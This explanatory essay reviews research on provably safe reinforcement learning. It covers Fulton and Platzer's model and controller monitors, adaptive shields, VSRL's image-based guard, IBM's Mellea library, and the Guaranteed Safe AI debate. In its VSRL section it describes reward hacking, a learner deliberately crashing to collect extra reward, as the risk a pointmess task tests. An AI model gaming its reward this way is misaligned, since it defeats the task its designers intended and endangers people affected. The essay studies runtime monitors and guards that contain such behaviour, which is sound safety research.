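In a second test, a car had to cross an intersection and then deal with a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of models at the start of each subtask. This partly addresses the worry about discarding a model too soon, if the world changes only where the designer expects it to. Fulton and Platzer give no figures for this test.

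In both cases, they translated the monitors by hand from the C code that ModelPlex produces into Python. An error in the translation would have left the car unprotected even though the proofs still held. They note that a verified way to turn the model into executable code existed, but that they chose Python for convenience.

### From a list of models to a range of values

A car's braking rate could be anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s², so no finite list can cover every possibility. The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues don't need a list because the controller relies only on a bound. For the stop-sign car, the invariant would become v² ≤ 2·b_low·(m−x), where b_low is a lower bound on the braking rate. Their framework requires that tightening a bound never makes a safe state unsafe. This invariant meets that requirement because raising b_low only enlarges the set of safe states.

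The bound comes from noisy measurements. Suppose each reading of the braking rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the bound must have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being wrong. A single reading of 5 m/s² supports a bound of only 2.4 m/s², which is below the 3 m/s² the engineer already assumed. If 25 independent readings average 5 m/s², the standard deviation of the average is only 0.1 m/s², and the bound rises to about 4.48 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car could then accelerate from about 27 m away instead of 35 m.

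Each such inference might be wrong, so it uses up part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe for its whole run with probability at least one minus the budget. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but the shield keeps working.

A second learned policy decides when to use the budget and which readings to combine. It can see that a reading exists but not its value, because if it could select favorable readings, the system would soon overestimate how well its brakes work. For the same reason, the system may not reuse a reading in a later round.

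They tested the shields in four simulated tasks, one of them in two versions. The table gives averages over three runs. The fixed shield is in the style of justified speculative control and never updates its bounds.

| Task | Training crashes, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing a hill repeatedly | 110.7 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
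| Train, irregular track, precise sensors | 102.7 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train, regular track, noisy sensors | 94.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 325.7 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, during or after training. The fixed shield greatly reduced rewards. The adaptive one recovered more than half of that loss in every task, and the robot earned slightly more reward with it than with no shield. The robot task shows most clearly why a shielded learner needs to gather information. The robot has to cross a river by a bridge whose position it doesn't know, and it can see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. It never learned to cross under the fixed shield, but with the adaptive one it learned to walk to the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

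The budgets were one in ten million per episode in every task but the first, and three runs can't confirm a probability that small. Confidence in them has to come from the proof, which assumes that the equations hold for some value of the unknowns, that the initial bounds are true and that the sensor noise follows the stated distribution. So the method still needs an accurate model, but that model can be any member of a family, which is a much easier requirement to meet. But the proofs take expert labour. The four tasks generated 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them with trivial help or none, and each of the others took an experienced user up to an hour.

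### Models that a program writes for itself

In all these methods, a person decides in advance what might be wrong with the model. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, wants systems to do this themselves. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. A "foundation world model" would be a lasting, reusable model of an open environment. A system could query it when given a new task, and it would include a running estimate of its own reliability.

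Part of the agenda is close to model update learning. Delgrange proposes to build on safe policy improvement, a family of methods that keep a set of models consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it is provably no worse than the old one under all of them. Fulton and Platzer apply a similar test to each action, but for safety instead of improvement. Delgrange notes that the existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

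The larger change is that a language model would write the new models of the world. For example, when a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked, the language model would write a new description of the warehouse as a program in a formal language. A verifier would check the program against the robot's requirements and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program until it passed. The robot would then act on the verified program, collect new observations and repeat the process.

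The verifier in this loop can establish that a plan is safe in the warehouse the program describes, but not that the description matches the real warehouse. A language model that overlooked the forklifts could produce a program that passes every check. Delgrange proposes continually measuring how far the world model can be trusted and treating rarely visited places as uncertified, so that the robot does not take a promising shortcut until it has evidence about it. Doing this reliably is an open problem. Delgrange expects verification to be a bottleneck and small errors in the world model to build up as the loop repeats.

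## What did Fulton think was still missing, and how has he pursued it since?

Both of Fulton and Platzer's methods take the positions and speeds of everything that matters as given. A real car has to work out from camera images that there is a stop sign ahead and how far away it is. In their 2019 workshop paper, Fulton and colleagues list this among three assumptions behind existing safety proofs that break down in real autonomous systems:

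1. The system knows the state of the world in symbols, such as the sign's position *m*, at least to within some known error.
2. The designer knows every decision that each agent might make, including other drivers. The model may leave their choices open, but it must not leave any out.
3. The designer knows the physics well enough to predict how those decisions affect positions, speeds and anything else that safety depends on.

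Fulton and his colleagues call it "premature" to give up on proof because of such a list, as many do, and they reject the usual alternative, test driving, as unworkable. They argue that a system can do some of the missing work while it runs. It can extract positions from images and apply the proved constraints to them. It can also keep checking its assumptions about behaviour and physics, and build a corrected model when they fail. This is more a research programme than a rebuttal, and it is least developed on other agents. The paper treats their decisions together with the physics and offers no separate way to predict what a pedestrian will do.

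### Early experiments with images

Fulton and colleagues tried parts of the programme in FOSSIL, a system that learns from images. To find an object, FOSSIL compares a small picture of it with each part of the screen. In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird has to avoid a coyote and a car while picking up seed. FOSSIL's guard detects only objects that matter to safety, which excludes the seed, but the learner receives the whole screen and can still learn to collect it.

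One experiment tested several researchers' suggestion of reducing the learner's reward whenever the guard rejects an action, so that the learner comes to avoid unsafe actions by itself. The penalty made overall performance worse and did not steer the learner away from unsafe states. This could happen with the stop-sign car, which gets the most reward by stopping close to the sign. The guard also rejects acceleration most often there, so a penalty would teach the car to stop too early.

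In another experiment, a version called FOSSIL+ knew which actions it could take but had to learn what they did. The limits it derived from its learned model were far better than those based on the designers' assumptions. Fulton and colleagues take this as support for their preferred response to a wrong model, which is to replace it with a new model and a new proof. The experiment, which they call exploratory, supports only part of this. It suggests that learned models can be more accurate, but a learner must try an action before it knows the effect, and nothing guarantees that the trial is safe.

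They also found it hard to define a correct vision system. They suggest partial requirements, for instance that objects persist from one moment to the next, move in physically plausible ways and remain recognisable in different light. Existing tools are poorly suited to checking these. Tools like KeYmaera X can analyse change over time, but typically only for models with 10 to 15 differential equations. Tools for verifying image-processing networks can handle far more variables but don't account for time.

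### How VSRL works

Fulton extended the approach in Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL) with Nathan Hunt of MIT and four other co-authors. The published version of their paper, *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2021.

Before the learner takes its first action, engineers prove a model safe in KeYmaera X and extract its controller monitor, as in the 2018 method. At this stage they also train an object detector, a neural network that locates objects in an image. They need only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. A program flips and rotates the objects and pastes them onto the background in random places to produce as many labelled training images as needed. The detector learns to estimate, for each point in the image, the probability that the point is the centre of a particular kind of object.

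Every action that the learner proposes then goes through the following steps:

```
positions := detector(image)
if the controller monitor rejects the action at these positions:
    action := a random choice among the actions it accepts
carry out the action
give the learner the new image and the reward
```

The 2018 method had the learner choose from a list of safe actions. VSRL lets the learner propose any action and replaces those the monitor rejects, so the monitor becomes part of the learner's environment. When accelerating is unsafe, for example, pressing the accelerator does something else. The learning algorithm can therefore run unchanged. The earlier, 2020 version of *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* explains why the replacement is random. If the monitor always substituted the same safe action, proposing either action would have the same result, and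 the learner would have no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. A random substitute has less predictable results, which will probably teach the learner to avoid the unsafe action.

Fulton and his co-authors prove that the best policy with the guard earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it, where "safe" means acceptable to the monitor. The guard does not change a policy that never proposes an unsafe action, and a safe policy without the guard can match the behavior of any guarded policy. Suppose that, in a state where accelerating is unsafe, a policy brakes with a probability of 20%, holds its speed with 20% and accelerates with 60%. The guard divides the 60% equally between the two safe actions, so the car brakes half the time and holds its speed half the time. A safe policy could use those same probabilities without a guard and earn the same reward. The theorem does not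 guarantee that the learner will find the best policy.

### What VSRL assumes

VSRL's safety guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every object within a distance ε of its true position. (In the stop-sign formula, *ε* was the time between decisions.)
2. The system starts in a safe state, and after any series of safe actions at least one safe action is still available.
3. The equations of motion allow every movement that can actually happen.
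4. The model of the controller covers everything that the controller can do.

The 2020 version called all four "mild and reasonable". The published version calls the bound on detector errors strong, because nobody has a method for verifying that a detector satisfies such a bound and there is no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. For example, a detector that overlooks a stop sign reports no position, so allowing for a margin of error doesn't help.

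VSRL also drops the model monitor, so if rain weakened the car's brakes, the guard would keep applying the dry-road limits. Fulton and his co-authors leave the problem of learning or repairing the model to future work.

The safety theorem itself concerns the positions that the detector reports. Whether the real car is safe depends on the margin. In the paper's introductory example, the detector may misplace an object by up to ε/2, so the distance between two objects may be wrong by up to ε, and the model keeps the detected distance above ε. (As printed, the example has the vehicle moving away from the obstacle. Swapping the two positions gives the intended model.)

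In the stop-sign example, suppose the camera can overestimate the distance to the sign by up to 1 m. The guard then subtracts 1 m from the measured distance. At 10 m/s, the car may accelerate only if the measured distance is at least 26.4 m, instead of 25.4 m. The true distance is then at least 25.4 m, so accelerating is safe.

The theorem also requires the detected positions to move as the equations predict. Detection errors change from one image to the next, so a car that moves 7.5 m might appear to have moved 7 m or 8 m. The stop-sign equations do not allow this variation. Taken literally, the theorem covers it only if the model includes it.

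### No unsafe actions in four simulated tasks

Fulton and his co-authors compared VSRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. VSRL also used PPO as its learner, so the guard was the only difference. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
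|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Xs and avoiding Os | 14,108 | 0 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Collecting "pointmesses" among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The 2020 version reported different results for the first task, with 7,500 unsafe actions for PPO and a reward of 10.5 for both methods. The guard's apparent benefit in that task is therefore present only in the later figures. The other three rows are the same in both versions.

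In the first task, the detector located the player and the Os but not the Xs, and the learner still learned to collect the Xs. This supports the decision to let the learner use the whole image. In cruise control, the guarded learner earned almost twice as much reward as PPO. That is better evidence that a guard can improve performance than the 2018 experiment, where the guarded car mostly fell behind.

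The pointmess task tests what happens when an agent could earn more reward by breaking the safety rule. The agent earns reward by picking up objects called pointmesses on its way to a goal. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and a random number of new pointmesses take its place. Crashing on purpose and then collecting the new pointmesses would be an example of reward hacking, in which a learner exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the intended task. Fulton and his co-authors compare this with the difficulty of setting a reward that correctly weighs a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency. VSRL avoids the difficulty because the monitor rejects a collision regardless of how much reward it would bring.

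In practice, PPO hit obstacles but did not gain reward by doing so, and it ended with slightly less reward than VSRL. Both learners struggled with the task. The experiment confirms that the guard prevents crashes, but it does not show the guard stopping a learner that had found how to increase its reward by crashing.

The zeros are also weak evidence of how the system would perform with real cameras. The simulated scenes were visually simple, with the same few objects the detector had trained on, and separate sensors supplied speed and heading in the three tasks with continuous motion. Fulton and his co-authors suggest next testing the detectors against images designed to fool them.

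### Checking language models with Mellea

At IBM Research, Fulton now leads the development of Mellea, an open-source library for writing programs that use language models, with Hendrik Strobelt. In an interview with IBM Research, Fulton says it is easy to build a demonstration that works on 90% of examples, but a 10% failure rate is "unacceptable" if nobody knows where the failures will occur. He compares it to an email program that fails to send every tenth message, or sends it to everyone. The interview is undated, but it describes IBM's Granite 4.0 models as new and ChatGPT's breakthrough as three years old, which suggests late 2025.

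Mellea uses a pattern called "instruct, validate, repair". A program gives the model an instruction, checks the output against stated requirements, and sends it back for correction if it fails. Strobelt's example is an invitation to an office party that must be engaging and no longer than 100 words. In Fulton's example, a legal brief, the program extracts each citation, looks it up in the case law and rejects any that do not exist.

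Suppose a model gets a step wrong 10% of the time, and a check catches nine out of ten errors without ever rejecting a correct answer. If the program retries until an answer passes, and each attempt is independent, the error rate falls to about 1.1%. A task that requires ten such steps would then succeed about 90% of the time, compared with 35% without checks. This is one reason to divide a task into small steps that a program can check separately. Fulton wants to use this approach to make small, cheap models do the work of large ones.

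Fulton and Strobelt presented this as ordinary software engineering in *Introduction to Generative Computing*, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference on 2 December 2025. Programmers build a system from modules with contracts, which specify what each module needs and what it must deliver, so that they can predict how the system will fail. A language model has no such modules. Its capabilities are spread across billions of parameters, with no natural way to isolate and verify one behaviour, according to *Generative Computing and the Future of AI Software Development*, ICML's abstract of a talk on IBM's approach. IBM's researchers therefore also train small add-on modules for particular jobs. According to the abstract, these can match or outperform prompting at checking constraints and detecting invented facts, at lower cost.

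Like the controller monitor, Mellea checks what an untrusted system proposes before anyone acts on it, and neither check depends on how that system works inside. But Mellea has no model of the world and no proof that outputs passing its checks are safe. A citation may exist without supporting the argument, and no exact test can establish that an invitation is engaging. The stop-sign car can also fall back on braking, which its proof covers. If a Mellea program runs out of attempts, it can detect the failure, but its programmer has to decide what should happen next.

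In the interview, Fulton focuses on reliability and cost and does not discuss catastrophic risk or AI governance. He says that if he were a doctoral student today, he would probably study general-purpose robotics, which he expects to have its ChatGPT moment within a few years.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want to use proof to guard against much larger dangers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would rest on a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which establishes that the system meets the specification in that model. The stop-sign proof has the same structure, with the equations of motion as its world model, x ≤ m as its specification,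 and KeYmaera X as its verifier.

The proposal is far more ambitious. Its examples include self-driving cars, but also household robots, medical advice and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. A rule like "do not pass the sign" can be written as a single inequality, but nobody has an agreed formula for "do not cause harm". Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work of writing proofs, but faster proving wouldn't correct errors in the world model.

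*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as its most substantive critics. The central objection is that proofs apply to symbols, and the physical world is hard to translate into symbols. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists.

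Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step, a system proved safe in the model stays safe for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. For a car that makes one decision a second, with *p* at one in a million, this lower bound is 99.6% for an hour of driving but only about 70% for 100 hours. The reply is sound, but it means a useful long-term guarantee needs an extremely reliable model. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In their view, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

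In another reply, Agustin Martinez Suñe rejects the charge that the approach promises a failure rate of zero. The specification can instead set a limit on the probability of harm.

Fulton's results give the defenders a small-scale working example. They show that a proof about simple physics can constrain an unverified learner, and that the constraint can still hold when the system works from images instead of exact positions. The critics can point out that his successes came in simulations where the designers knew the physics or had included the right version of it among their candidates. When the model stayed wrong, the 2018 method often crashed. VSRL also relies on an assumption about the detector that its inventors cannot verify. Fulton's move to software without world models isn't evidence for either side, since Mellea addresses a different problem.

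A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. Fulton and Platzer's guarantee depends on an accurate model, and the model monitor tests that accuracy, so monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, although on the wet road the warning came too late. When the monitor detects that the model is wrong, the 2018 method allows every action, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want such a monitor to hand control to a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state.

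### An agenda from October 2026

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two sides in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as language models and models that also process images. Zheng and colleagues advise engineers to verify the parts around a foundation model that they can specify precisely, rather than try to prove the whole model correct. In their approach, the model controls the machine only while runtime monitors confirm that the conditions for safety hold. If those conditions fail, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

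Most of this resembles VSRL with a fallback added, but the agenda would also change what the vision system passes to the guard. Zheng and colleagues warn that if the vision system misses a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows may be formally correct but based on a false picture of the scene. They want the vision system to report its uncertainty about each object, and to output "unknown" when the conditions it was built for no longer hold. If a parked truck might be hiding a stop sign, the car could then slow down, whereas VSRL's detector would report no sign.

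They give language models a role similar to the one in Mellea. A model may propose a specification, program or proof, but an independent checker has to accept it, and any counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt. They recommend starting with tasks where such a checker already exists, then working towards complete machines. Proving properties of a general-purpose model's unrestricted behaviour remains a long-term challenge, and they do not require it before such a model is used in a car.
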